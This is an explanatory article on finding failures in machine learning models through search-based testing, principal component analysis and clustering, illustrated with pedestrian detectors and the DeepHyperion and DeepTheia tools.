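# Search-based testing, principal component analysis and clustering for finding failures in machine learning models

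## Performance insufficiencies and the three techniques

Machine learning models often fail on particular kinds of input. A model may be right on almost every input in a test set but wrong on nearly all photographs taken at night, for example, and its overall accuracy does not reveal this. Engineers use three techniques to look for these kinds of input. Search-based testing uses an optimisation algorithm to generate new inputs that bring the model closer to failure. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces data with many features to the few directions along which the data vary most. Clustering groups similar inputs without predefined labels.

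Suppose a car maker tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images. In 200 of them, the pedestrian wears dark clothes at night, and the detector misses 190 of these pedestrians. It makes 98 mistakes on the other 9,800 images, for a total of 288 mistakes and an accuracy of 97.1%, but its accuracy on the night images is 5%. The night images make up 2% of the test set and account for two thirds of the mistakes. A second detector with 288 mistakes spread across all kinds of images would have the same overall accuracy. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of images. If a fifth of the images from the road were like these night images, the first detector would be right about 80% of the time.

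### Failures, faults and insufficiencies

A failure is a wrong or unacceptable output on one input, here one missed pedestrian. A fault is the defect in the model, its data or its training that produces failures. Researchers use these terms loosely. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, use "bug" for any imperfection that makes a learning system deviate from its required behaviour, and they note that it may be in the data, the training code or the underlying software library. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use "defect" for errors, faults and failures alike.

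The terms "performance insufficiency" and "triggering condition" come from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, which deals with vehicle systems that are dangerous although nothing in them is broken. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken electronics and faulty software. ISO (2022) defines a performance insufficiency as a limitation of technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance in a driving scenario that sets off the system's reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and whatever circumstance led to the misidentification is the triggering condition.

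ISO uses the term "functional insufficiencies" for both performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification, where the developers left something, such as an uncommon road sign, out of the description of what the system should do. The definitions also cover systems that are meant to catch human lapses. In one of ISO's examples, a car with highway assistance has a camera that monitors the driver for inattention. Harm requires the driver to be inattentive while one triggering condition sends the car on a wrong path and another makes the camera miss the inattention.

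Faults and insufficiencies are not sharply distinct, and ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be seen as systematic faults. In learned models, a fault often causes an insufficiency. In the pedestrian example, the fault might be a training set with hardly any night images. The detector's resulting weakness in low light is the performance insufficiency, darkness is the triggering condition, and each missed person is a failure.

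*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch (2024), applies the ISO vocabulary to deep neural networks to explain how such a weakness becomes dangerous on the road. It starts with a "safety concern", meaning the source of an insufficiency. For instance, a network's training data may never have included a certain type of stop sign. The network then has a functional insufficiency, which has no effect until a triggering condition occurs, in this case the unfamiliar sign at an intersection. The network misreads the sign, which is an "output insufficiency", and the car may drive on. But if the network confuses the sign with another that orders drivers to halt, the car still correctly stops. Only some wrong outputs are dangerous, so someone has to trace the effects of each kind through the rest of the vehicle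 to learn which ones matter.

### Why engineers need the conditions as well as the rate

The same wrong output can have unrelated causes. A network may miss a stop sign because its training data lacked that type of sign, or because someone placed an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead networks, in the scene. More training images of signs would help with the unfamiliar type, whereas for the patch Abrecht and colleagues mention training on adversarial examples and combining several sensors. They argue from this that working on the wrong outputs alone will not be enough. An engineer who knows only that the network misses 3% of stop signs cannot tell which remedy to choose.

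An error rate depends on the test set as well as the model. Sahu and Carlan note that it may not carry over to the conditions in which the system will operate, because the test set may be biased or imbalanced, or may contain few critical situations. They added deliberately difficult inputs to the test sets of a stop sign recogniser and a model that marks the track in images taken from trains. The measured performance of both models fell, even though the models had not changed. Abrecht and colleagues describe the opposite effect, usually unintended, in which a test set with too many large, unobstructed objects makes a detector look better than it will be in traffic. They add that average measures weight all mistakes equally, although mistaking a person for road surface is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck.

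Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues similarly argue in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019) that test sets give an overall evaluation but do not necessarily reveal systematic weaknesses, such as a pedestrian detector relying too heavily on the lower half of the body.

The rate is still needed. ISO lets manufacturers state acceptable risk as a number, such as a maximum count of incidents per hour. To estimate how many people a detector will miss in the dark each year, an engineer needs its failure rate in the dark and the share of driving that happens in the dark. But an engineer who knows the conditions in which the detector fails can collect the missing data, add a sensor, or forbid the system to operate at night, and none of those options follows from the figure of 97.1%.

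### Embeddings

Techniques that compare inputs need them as numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, but these are poorly suited to comparison because moving a pedestrian a few pixels to the left changes thousands of them without changing anything important. An embedding is a shorter list, commonly a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, that a neural network computes from the input. It usually consists of the activations of one of the network's later layers. Training tends to give similar embeddings to inputs that the network treats alike, so the distance or angle between two embeddings can be used to measure how similar two images or sentences are.

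Two inputs count as "similar" here if the network that computed their embeddings places them close together. Embeddings from the model under test show which inputs that model separates and which it mixes up, but two kinds of input that the model cannot tell apart will overlap. Embeddings from a separate network avoid this problem, but a network trained to recognise everyday objects, for example, may retain little about the direction of a person's gaze. The best choice of network depends on the purpose, and it affects the results of PCA and clustering more than most of the settings discussed below.

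### Search-based testing

Search-based testing came to machine learning from software engineering. *Search Based Software Engineering* (Harman, McMinn and colleagues, 2012) reduces the approach to two ingredients: a representation of candidate solutions that a program can alter, and a fitness function that scores each candidate. For tests of a driving system, the representation might be a list of numbers that a simulator turns into a scene. The fitness function might be the distance between the car and the nearest obstacle, which the search tries to minimize.

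Burton and colleagues write the goal as a formula. Let I be the set of possible inputs, M(i) the model's output on input i, A(i) the statement that i meets the assumptions under which the system should work, and G(i, M(i)) the statement that the output meets its safety guarantee. The search looks for an example of

∃ i ∈ I: A(i) ∧ ¬G(i, M(i)),

that is, for an input that satisfies the assumptions and on which the guarantee does not hold. The term A(i) is easy to overlook. Without it a search will happily return scenes in which another car falls from the sky, or in which a collision is unavoidable for any driver.

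The most common family of search methods imitates evolution. A genetic algorithm, as Harman and colleagues set it out, starts with a population of random candidates and then repeats a cycle:

1. It computes the fitness of every candidate.
2. It selects parents, with a preference for the fitter ones but some chance for the weaker.
3. It combines pairs of parents into offspring (crossover).
4. It changes some offspring slightly at random (mutation).
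5. It puts the offspring in the place of the old population and returns to the first step, until the budget runs out.

For example, a simulator might draw a pedestrian from three numbers: the distance, the brightness between 0 and 1, and the share of the body behind an obstacle. The detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence is at least 0.5, so a lower confidence means a fitter test. Four random scenes give confidences of 0.97, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.74. Selection picks the last two, one at 40 metres with brightness 0.7 and the other at 15 metres with brightness 0.3, both with a tenth of the body hidden. Crossover combines the 40-metre distance with the 0.3 brightness, and the confidence on the new scene is 0.58. A mutation then lowers the brightness to 0.2, and the confidence drops to 0.46. The detector misses the pedestrian, which is the first failure the search has found.

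None of the first four scenes was a failure, so a fitness function that only recorded pass or fail would have scored them all the same, and selection among them would have been random. For this reason, *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021), a tutorial chapter on testing conventional programs, advises against yes-or-no scores and recommends scores that change gradually and, if possible, measure the distance to the goal. The chapter's genetic algorithm keeps 20 candidates, picks each parent as the best of 6 drawn at random, and applies crossover and mutation with a probability of 0.7 each. On a small program that classifies body mass index, the score (mostly the percentage of code lines that the tests execute) rose from about 63 to about 86 in the first 100 generations, then took more than 600 further generations to reach 92.8.

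Simpler searches skip most of the cycle. Hill climbing keeps one candidate, tries small changes and accepts any improvement. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. The usual remedy is to restart from a new random point. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), which applies search to testing language models, describes an evolution strategy that uses only mutation and selection, in which the mutant replaces its parent if it scores at least as well. Fitness does not always measure closeness to failure. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, covers many methods that reward an input for activating neurons that earlier inputs left inactive. These methods depend on unusual activity inside the network accompanying wrong outputs, and such activity is a weaker guide than a direct measure of how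 close the output is to being wrong.

The natural comparison is random search. Yoo's lecture slides, *Random Search*, describe it as generating random solutions within a given budget and keeping the best, and treat it as the default sanity check for any cleverer method. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of fitness evaluations, because evaluations are the main expense in testing a large model. Both methods involve chance, so one run of each proves little. Harman and colleagues report that experimenters typically repeat each search 30 to 50 times.

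The check matters because the advantage over random search varies. For conventional object-oriented programs, Shamshiri and colleagues found that evolutionary algorithms are better at reaching complicated branches of the code, but that random search may be enough to cover most of the code in most classes. With learned controllers the gap can be much wider. In *Dynasto* (2026), a study of simulated driving, a genetic algorithm beat random search with a large effect size on both driving systems tested. *Dynasto* also separates valid failures from invalid ones, as A(i) does in the formula above, and attributes part of its advantage over an earlier method to the fact that the earlier method rewards every failure.

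*DreamTest* (2026) let each method propose 50 test configurations for agents trained by reinforcement learning and counted the new failures that the simulator confirmed. Random testing found fewer than one on average in a parking task and in a small self-driving car, and at most four with a walking humanoid. The best variants of *DreamTest* found 10.2, 7.7 and 12.7, respectively. These variants rank candidates with surrogates, which are learned models that predict the outcome of a test without running the simulator, so the difference reflects both prediction and search. No search algorithm was best in all three environments.

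### Principal component analysis and UMAP

PCA needs no model and no notion of failure. It takes a table with n rows, one for each input, and p columns, one for each feature, which may be pixel values, measurements or the coordinates of an embedding. The first step is to subtract from each column its mean. Calling the result X, the covariance matrix is

C = XᵀX / n.

This p × p table holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. (Some textbooks divide by n − 1, which changes neither the directions nor the ratio below.) The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions u of length one for which

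C u = λ u

with some number λ, the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its direction. Sorted by eigenvalue, the first component is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the one with the most variance among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. An analyst keeps the first J components and describes each input by its J coordinates along them. The explained-variance ratio,

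(λ₁ + … + λ_J) / (λ₁ + … + λ_p),

gives the share of the total variance that survives. The mathematics is the same wherever people use the method: *Application of kernel principal component analysis for optical vector atomic magnetometry* goes through the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors for the spectra of a magnetic sensor, and *Data Mining Methods for Omics and Knowledge of Crude Medicinal Plants* gives the ratio for biological data.

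If two features each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 9 and 1. The first component points along the diagonal, where both features rise together. Keeping only that component reduces each input from two numbers to one and preserves 90% of the variance. The reduction can be far greater with embeddings, because many of their coordinates vary together.

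A direction that matters for failure can have little variance, because a small group of inputs adds little to it. If a group makes up a share q of the data and lies a distance d from the rest along some direction, it adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance in that direction. For the night images, with q = 0.02 and a distance of 3 standard deviations, this is about 0.18 on top of the ordinary variance of 1, which is hardly enough to place the direction among the leading components. If the analyst runs PCA only on the 288 images that the detector got wrong, q becomes 0.66 and the same shift adds about 2. The choice of inputs can therefore determine whether the failing group is visible. Variance also depends on units. A feature recorded in millimetres has a million times the variance of the same feature in metres, so analysts usually rescale features first.

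UMAP reduces dimensions non-linearly. It first links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, with stronger links for closer points, and then arranges the points in two or more dimensions so that their new links match the original ones as well as possible. The user chooses how many neighbours to consider and how tightly points may be packed. Because UMAP preserves neighbourhoods instead of variance, it can separate groups that lie on curved surfaces and that PCA would project onto one another. The result is hard to interpret geometrically because its axes have no meaning of their own, the distance between two far-apart groups is not very informative, and other settings or another random start can produce a different picture. UMAP is mostly used to plot datasets and to prepare embeddings for clustering. It helps with clustering because distances between points tend to become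 nearly equal in hundreds of dimensions.

### Clustering

K-means is the simplest widely used clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters k, and the algorithm places k centres, often at random data points. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The sum of squared distances between points and their centres never increases from one round to the next, so the procedure always ends. The final clusters may be poor, so users commonly run k-means from several starts and keep the best result. Squared distance favours round clusters of similar extent. K-means also puts every point in a cluster, so it would sort the 98 scattered mistakes among the pedestrian detector's 288 into groups even though they have nothing in common.

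DBSCAN can leave stray points out of every cluster. It has two parameters, a radius ε and a minimum number of points, minPts. A point is a core point if at least minPts points, itself included, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, so a cluster can grow from neighbour to neighbour into any shape. A non-core point within ε of a core point joins the edge of a cluster, and all remaining points are labelled noise. The user does not set the number of clusters, which is an advantage when nobody knows how many kinds of failure there are. But the result depends heavily on ε. If it is too small, most points become noise, and if it is too large, separate groups merge. A single ε also cannot suit a dataset in which one group is dense and another is sparse, and rare failures are likely to be sparse.

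Gaussian mixtures treat the data as random draws from k bell-shaped distributions. The density at a point x is

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k),

where μ is the centre of a component, Σ its covariance matrix, which gives it width and tilt, and π its share of the data. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, resembles k-means. It alternates between computing the probability that each point came from each component and re-estimating the components from those probabilities. The clusters may be stretched ellipses instead of balls, and membership comes in degrees: an image taken at dusk may belong 60% to a night component and 40% to a daylight one. The extra freedom means more numbers to estimate. In 512 dimensions one full covariance matrix has more than 130,000 of them, far too many to estimate from 288 failures, so here as well the analyst usually reduces the dimensions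 first.

All of these algorithms return clusters even from data without any real groups, so users want a score. The silhouette index works without knowledge of the true groups. For one point, let a be its mean distance to the other points of its own cluster, and let b be its mean distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette of the point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette lies between −1 and 1. A point with a = 2 and b = 5 has a silhouette of 0.6 and sits well inside its cluster, while a point with a = 4 and b = 3 has −0.25, which suggests that it belongs in the neighbouring cluster. The index for a whole clustering is the average over all points, and analysts often choose k, or ε, to maximise it. Like k-means, the index favours compact, round clusters, which puts the winding shapes that DBSCAN can find at a disadvantage. If the average leaves out DBSCAN's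 noise points, a setting that discards most of the data can also score well. Because the distances are between embeddings, ten photographs of the same street may form a compact cluster even though the model fails on them for four different reasons.

### What counts as an explanation

Researchers who apply these techniques often call their results explainable, a word with at least two senses in machine learning. One sense concerns the computation inside the model. Abrecht and colleagues consider that computation mostly impossible for humans to understand, because the network learns its own features, which are usually counterintuitive, and combines many of them in non-linear ways. Burton and colleagues nevertheless made some progress in understanding it. They looked for feature maps, the outputs of single filters in a network, that respond to the lower part of pedestrians' bodies, and then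 masked the lower half of the pedestrians in the images. The share of cases in which one such map was active fell from about 85% to 5%. They note that counting missed and falsely detected pedestrians would not have revealed what caused each prediction.

Search, PCA and clustering explain failures through properties of the inputs that a person can inspect. For example, an explanation might be that the detector misses people when the brightness is below 0.25, or that the images in a cluster show faces turned far to the left. These explanations do not identify which neurons are responsible, but an engineer can check them against new images and act on them, which is mostly what a safety case needs. Unless the inputs come from a simulator whose settings are known, someone has to look at the examples and name what they share, because a principal component is a weighted sum of features and a cluster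 is a list of members.

Search finds failures, and clustering groups them by what they share, which may not be what caused them. Some methods cluster only the inputs that a model gets wrong, in the hope that each group is a root cause cluster, whose members fail for the same reason. Others look in a labelled test set for underperforming slices, which are groups with a describable property and an unusually high error. Both approaches find correlations. If most of the 190 missed pedestrians wear dark clothes, stand on wet roads and appear in images from one camera, a cluster will contain all three properties, and any of them, or the combination, might be responsible. ISO calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can set off the reaction.

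Showing that darkness is a triggering condition requires an experiment. An engineer can brighten the night images without changing the rest of the scene, or darken daylight images on which the detector succeeded. Darkness is a triggering condition if the misses change with brightness and not with the wet road or the camera. The detector may be weak in the dark because it was trained on too few night images, or because the camera records too little light for any model to work with. Retraining it with a few thousand additional night images, and comparing it with a control model given the same number of additional daylight images, would help to distinguish these two causes.

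## DeepHyperion: searching a grid of input features for failures

Users of DeepHyperion, a testing tool from 2021, choose a few input features before the search instead of naming them afterwards. These are features that a program can measure, such as the boldness of a handwritten digit or the number of turns in a road. The tool then looks for failures at as many combinations of feature values as it can reach. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPHYPERION*, tried it on a digit classifier and on a model that steers a simulated car.

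### Choosing and measuring the features

Three of the researchers first looked at 30 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and rated whatever properties they noticed on a scale from −2 to 2. They settled on boldness, smoothness, discontinuity (how far the stroke breaks into separate pieces) and rotation. They then rated another 600 images and looked for formulas that matched the ratings. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, the total gap between the pieces of a digit with discontinuity at 0.90, and the slope of a line fitted through the pixels with rotation at 0.43. They dropped smoothness because the best formula for it reached only 0.05 and the raters often disagreed about how smooth a digit was.

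For roads, DeepHyperion measured the number of turns, the tightest curve and the range of directions. It also measured the car's driving by its mean distance from the lane centre and the variation in its steering angle.

The tool also needs a way to change inputs while keeping them valid. DeepHyperion represents a digit as a set of curves, shifts the points that control their shape, and redraws the image. It represents a road as a smooth line through control points and rejects roads that cross themselves or leave a fixed square. The results look more natural than images with altered pixels, but someone has to write a representation like this for each kind of input, which is very hard for ordinary photographs.

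### How MAP-Elites fills the grid

The search algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. One of their examples is a search for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight. A candidate in MAP-Elites competes only with the current occupant of its own cell, rather than with all other candidates as in the genetic algorithm described earlier.

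For the digit classifier, the fitness of an image x is

f(x) = c₅(x) − max c_j(x), with j ranging over the other digits,

where c₅ is the classifier's confidence that the image shows a five, the correct answer for all the digits in the experiment. A lower value is closer to failure, and a negative value means that the classifier chose another digit. For the car, the fitness is the smallest value during the drive of w/2 − d, where w is the width of the lane and d the car's distance from its centre. To find the cell, the tool multiplies each feature value by a constant α and rounds down. The search then runs as follows:

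1. It places a varied set of starting inputs in the grid and keeps only the one closest to failure in each cell.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and mutates a copy of its occupant.
3. It measures the features and the fitness of the mutant.
4. It stores the mutant if the mutant's cell is empty or holds an input further from failure, and otherwise discards it.
5. It returns to the second step until the time runs out.

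Suppose each cell covers 50 light pixels (α = 0.02) and 5 units of discontinuity (α = 0.2), and the search starts with two images of the digit five. Image A has 120 light pixels and a discontinuity of 3. Since 120 × 0.02 = 2.4 and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which round down to 2 and 0, it goes in column 2, row 0. The classifier's confidence is 0.95 for a five and 0.03 for a six, so the image's fitness is 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. Image B has 70 light pixels and a discontinuity of 12, so it goes in column 1, row 2. Its fitness is 0.65.

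A mutant of A has 130 light pixels and lands in the same cell with a fitness of 0.45, so it replaces A. A mutant of this new image has 155 light pixels, which puts it in the empty column 3. The classifier gives it 0.40 for a five and 0.55 for a six, a fitness of −0.15 and the first failure. Next, a mutant of B falls in B's cell with a fitness of 0.75, and the search discards it. Another mutant of B has only 45 light pixels and a fitness of 0.30. It is not a failure, but its cell is empty, so it stays. The grid now looks like this:

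| Discontinuity | 0–49 light pixels | 50–99 | 100–149 | 150–199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to under 15 | 0.30 | 0.65 | | |
| 5 to under 10 | | | | |
| 0 to under 5 | | | 0.45 | −0.15 |

A search that prefers the fittest parents would now concentrate on the bold digit, whose fitness is −0.15. MAP-Elites picks each of the four occupants equally often, so it keeps mutating the thin, broken digit too, which may lead to a different kind of failure.

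The doctoral thesis *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes an improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, which favours inputs whose mutants have often earned a place in the grid. Every input starts with a score of 1. After the search first selects an input, its score is the number of its mutants that earned a place divided by the number of times it has been selected. DeepHyperion-CS also stops lowering the fitness at −0.1, so that the search does not spend time making known failures more extreme.

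### Failures found and cells filled

The digit classifier was a small convolutional network with 99.8% accuracy on the MNIST test set. The driving model used DAVE-2, a network design from the chip maker Nvidia, and had learned from a simulator's autopilot on 30 random roads. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DLFuzz, which perturbs pixels and favors changes that activate new neurons, and with DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs where only one fails. They used DLFuzz only on the digits because it cannot generate roads. They ran each tool 30 times for an hour on the digit classifier and 10 times for ten hours on the driving model.

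DeepHyperion produced an average of 7,292 failing digits per run with rotation and boldness as its axes, and 2,658 and 1,163 with the other two pairs of features. DLFuzz averaged 111 and DeepJanus 43. On the car, DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failures per run, depending on the features, while DeepJanus found about 5.

Many of those failures are near-copies of one another, so the number of cells with at least one failure is a better measure. The grids had up to 25 cells along each axis, or 625 in total. For each pair of features, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells on the digits and in about 10 to 53 on the car. With the car's two driving features as axes, the search filled 112 cells in all, about 18% of a 625-cell grid.

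The advantage over DeepJanus is smaller in Zohdinasab's thesis. DeepJanus returns only its best results and discards many other inputs, whereas every input that DeepHyperion generates competes for a cell, so Zohdinasab counted the discarded inputs too. On the digits, the grid-based tools still found failures in more cells, but they filled at most about three times as many cells as their rivals, compared with up to eight times in the 2021 paper. On a newly trained driving model, DeepJanus found failures in about as many cells as DeepHyperion-CS for two of the three pairs of features. DeepHyperion-CS outperformed the original DeepHyperion in five of six comparisons across both systems.

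### Reading the map

The finished grid can be displayed with an image in each cell that fails or comes close to failing. A second kind of map shows the share of all generated inputs in each cell that failed. Zohdinasab and colleagues mark a cell as a likely cause of failure if this share exceeds 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 0.65. The second condition excludes cells with very few inputs. With a 95% interval, a cell where all seven inputs failed has a lower end of 0.646 and is excluded, while a cell where all eight failed has a lower end of 0.676 and is marked.

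For the digits, the marked regions include thin fives that lean to the left. Bold fives also tend to cause failures when part of the stroke closes into a circle, because they then resemble a six or a nine. An engineer can respond by, for example, collecting more thin, left-leaning digits.

The driving maps are harder to use. The clearest region of failure appeared where the car drove close to the edge of its lane and often changed its steering angle. But the fitness function also measures distance from the lane centre, so this map partly restates the failure. It does not give a triggering condition in the sense of ISO 21448, because an engineer cannot tell in advance from the road that the car will drive near the edge. The map for the number of turns and the tightest curve, which are properties of the road itself, had no region with a high share of failures.

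DeepAtash-LR, another tool in the thesis, generates failing roads for one chosen cell. Zohdinasab retrained the driving model with 80% of these roads and tested it on the rest. Before retraining, the car failed on all the held-out roads. Afterwards, it completed 57% to 75% of them, depending on the features. On ten ordinary roads, its success rate fell from 100% to 93% in the worst case. Roads from the chosen cells were therefore useful for repairing the model, although the experiment had no control model retrained on extra ordinary roads.

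### Comparison with other explanations

The thesis also compares feature maps with two common ways of explaining a single prediction. Integrated Gradients scores each pixel or word by how strongly the output responds to it along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME perturbs parts of the input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Zohdinasab applied all three to 250 misclassified fives and to 250 positive film reviews that a text classifier had labelled negative. For the reviews, the features were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs.

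She clustered the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and LIME and checked whether the clusters matched the cells of the feature maps. Her similarity score for two groupings is 1 if every group in one lies inside a single group in the other. The average was 0.65 for Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for LIME, which is what a cluster of 100 inputs scores if 23 of them belong to a different group. So sorting failures by feature cell gives noticeably different groups from sorting them by heatmap.

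She then asked software engineering researchers which explanations gave a plausible reason for each mistake. They could choose several or none.

| | Digits (290 answers) | Film reviews (190 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None | 37% | 13% |

Preferences varied widely between images. For one digit, 23 of the 29 participants chose Integrated Gradients and 5 chose the feature map, while for another, 2 chose Integrated Gradients and 12 chose the feature map. The two kinds of explanation seem to complement each other, but the large share of "none" answers for digits suggests that neither is good enough. The survey measured only whether participants found an explanation plausible, not whether it identified the real cause.

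### DeepTheia: features without human raters

DeepTheia, also from the thesis, doesn't require people to define features. It computes an embedding of each input, using either the model under test or a separate image network, VGG16. It then uses PCA to reduce the embedding to two components, which become the axes of a grid of 25 by 25 cells. For photographs, it also replaces the hand-written input model with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that takes the photograph to be mutated and a prompt such as "A photo of pizza", and returns a variation.

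Zohdinasab tested DeepTheia on MNIST and on photographs of pizzas and teddy bears from ImageNet, a large image collection. She used impurity to measure how well the cells separate failures from correct predictions. A cell's impurity is 1 − (p² + q²), where p is the share of failures in the cell and q = 1 − p. A cell with nine failures and one correct prediction has an impurity of 0.18, and the maximum is 0.5. On MNIST, the grids with features chosen by people had average impurities of 0.031 to 0.083 and 269 to 289 filled cells. DeepTheia had an average impurity of 0.028 and 263 filled cells with the classifier's own embeddings, and 0.052 and 346 with embeddings from VGG16. When the classifier under test was deliberately undertrained and its own embeddings were used, the impurity rose to 0.169. On the photographs, DeepTheia with VGG16 had an impurity of 0.011 for pizzas and 0.047 for teddy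 bears.

These figures are hard to interpret without the overall share of failures. If 1% of inputs fail and the failures are scattered at random, a typical large cell has an impurity of about 0.02, even though the grid does not separate failing inputs from passing ones. Cells with a single input, which made up about 40% of the filled cells, always have an impurity of 0.

In a survey, 78% of answers rated four images from one cell as more alike than four from distant cells. This is encouraging, but the axes have no names, so a person who sees a cell full of misclassified pizzas has to work out what they have in common. DeepHyperion's chosen features make this unnecessary. The two components may also be largely unrelated to failure. Work on readable features has continued in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), which cites DeepHyperion, and *SeFaR* (2026), which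 cites its improved version.

### Missing features and empty cells

A grid of boldness and rotation cannot reveal a weakness that depends on neither. If the classifier fails on fives with a short top bar, those failures will be scattered over many cells. Smoothness may matter to the digit classifier, but it is absent from every map because nobody found a way to measure it. Adding features soon becomes expensive, since 25 cells per axis give 625 cells for two features, 15,625 for three and 390,625 for four. (A later section compares these grids with TopoMap, which divides a set of test inputs into regions.)

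According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may be empty either because no input with those features can exist or because the search did not find one. In the digit experiments, the original DeepHyperion missed inputs that do exist, leaving a large region of strongly left-leaning digits empty. DeepHyperion-CS reached that region with the same time budget and found many failures there.

A filled cell where no failures have been found may also be unsafe. Zohdinasab placed the MNIST training images in a grid of boldness and discontinuity and compared it with the results of DeepHyperion-CS. DeepHyperion-CS found failures in about 101 cells that had no training images, and in another 61 where the classifier was right on every training image.

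### Invalid inputs

A generated image counts as a failure when the classifier's prediction differs from the label of the original image. The classifier is wrong only if that label still applies to the generated image. If the original image shows a five, the search rewards changes that lower the classifier's confidence in "five", and these changes can turn the image into a six.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. They asked 220 people to judge images from five generators. DeepHyperion was not among them, but DeepJanus was, and it uses the same curves to represent digits. On MNIST, all of its images were valid and 93% of those kept their label. On photographs of house numbers, 61% were valid and only 9% of the valid ones kept their label, so roughly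 one image in 18 was a genuine mistake by the classifier. (These figures leave out images on which the two judges disagreed.)

The two automatic checks that Riccio and Tonella tested agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but they rejected almost all of the house numbers that DeepJanus generated, including many that people could read.

For DeepTheia, Zohdinasab relies on the prompt to preserve the label, and she surveyed people about similarity, not labels. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, asked people about labels for another search that used Stable Diffusion on the same two classes. Between 86% and 93% of the valid pizza images still showed a pizza, but only 49% to 56% of the valid teddy bear images still showed a teddy bear. Their search altered the generator's internal numbers instead of varying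 a photograph, so DeepTheia's figures may differ, but a prompt alone clearly doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its label.

### Search yield and the failure rate in use

The digit classifier gets 11 of the 892 fives in the MNIST test set wrong, or 1.2%, yet DeepHyperion produced 7,292 failing fives in an hour. These figures are compatible because the search looks for failures, and the number it finds depends on how it searches. Maryam and colleagues show this with a genetic algorithm on another digit classifier. Using the same classifier and the same 99 starting images, the search made 4 of the images fail with a small initial mutation step and all 99 with a step ten times as large.

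An invented example separates two sources of distortion. Suppose digits in actual use fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of use | Failure rate in use | Share of search | Failures in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0.1% | 20% | 5% |
| Bold | 2.5% | 2% | 30% | 40% |
| Thin and left-leaning | 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The failure rate in use is 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.025 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.20, or about 0.25%. In the search, 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 58% of the inputs fail. Part of the gap arises because half of the search's inputs come from a group that is rare in use. An engineer who knows each group's share of use can correct for this by weighting the search's failure rates by those shares, which gives 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.025 × 0.40 + 0.005 × 0.90 = 6.3%. That is still about 25 times too high, because the search also favours unusually difficult digits within each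 group. Similarly, when DeepHyperion marks a cell with a share of failures above 0.8, a real digit with those features may be much less likely to fail.

To estimate the real rate, an engineer has to collect digits from actual use, sort them into the same cells and label them. Rare groups require a lot of data. If thin, left-leaning digits make up 0.5% of use, a random sample needs about 40,000 digits to contain 200 of them.

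## Principal components of a network's hidden layers

DeepTheia uses the first two principal components of an embedding as the axes of its grid. These components capture the most variance, but they may be irrelevant to failure, and a component with hardly any variance may account for all the failures.

### A component with 99% of the variance

Suppose an engineer describes images from a driver-monitoring camera by two features, image brightness and eye openness. Brightness has a variance of 100, openness has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first component is brightness, which accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance.

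Now suppose that openness follows a bell curve and that the model fails whenever openness is more than 1.5 standard deviations below its mean, which happens in 6.7% of images. If the engineer keeps only the first component and divides the images into five equal groups from dark to bright, the failure rate is 6.7% in every group. If the engineer instead divides them into fifths by the discarded second component, the failure rate is 33% in the lowest fifth and zero in the other four.

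Running PCA on the failures alone would not help here. All the failures have low openness, so openness varies even less among them, with a variance of about 0.15. PCA on the failures helped with the pedestrian detector because the night images differed from the other failures. A trait that failures share often shows up in the components with the least variance, so the engineer has to compare failing images with passing ones along every component to find it.

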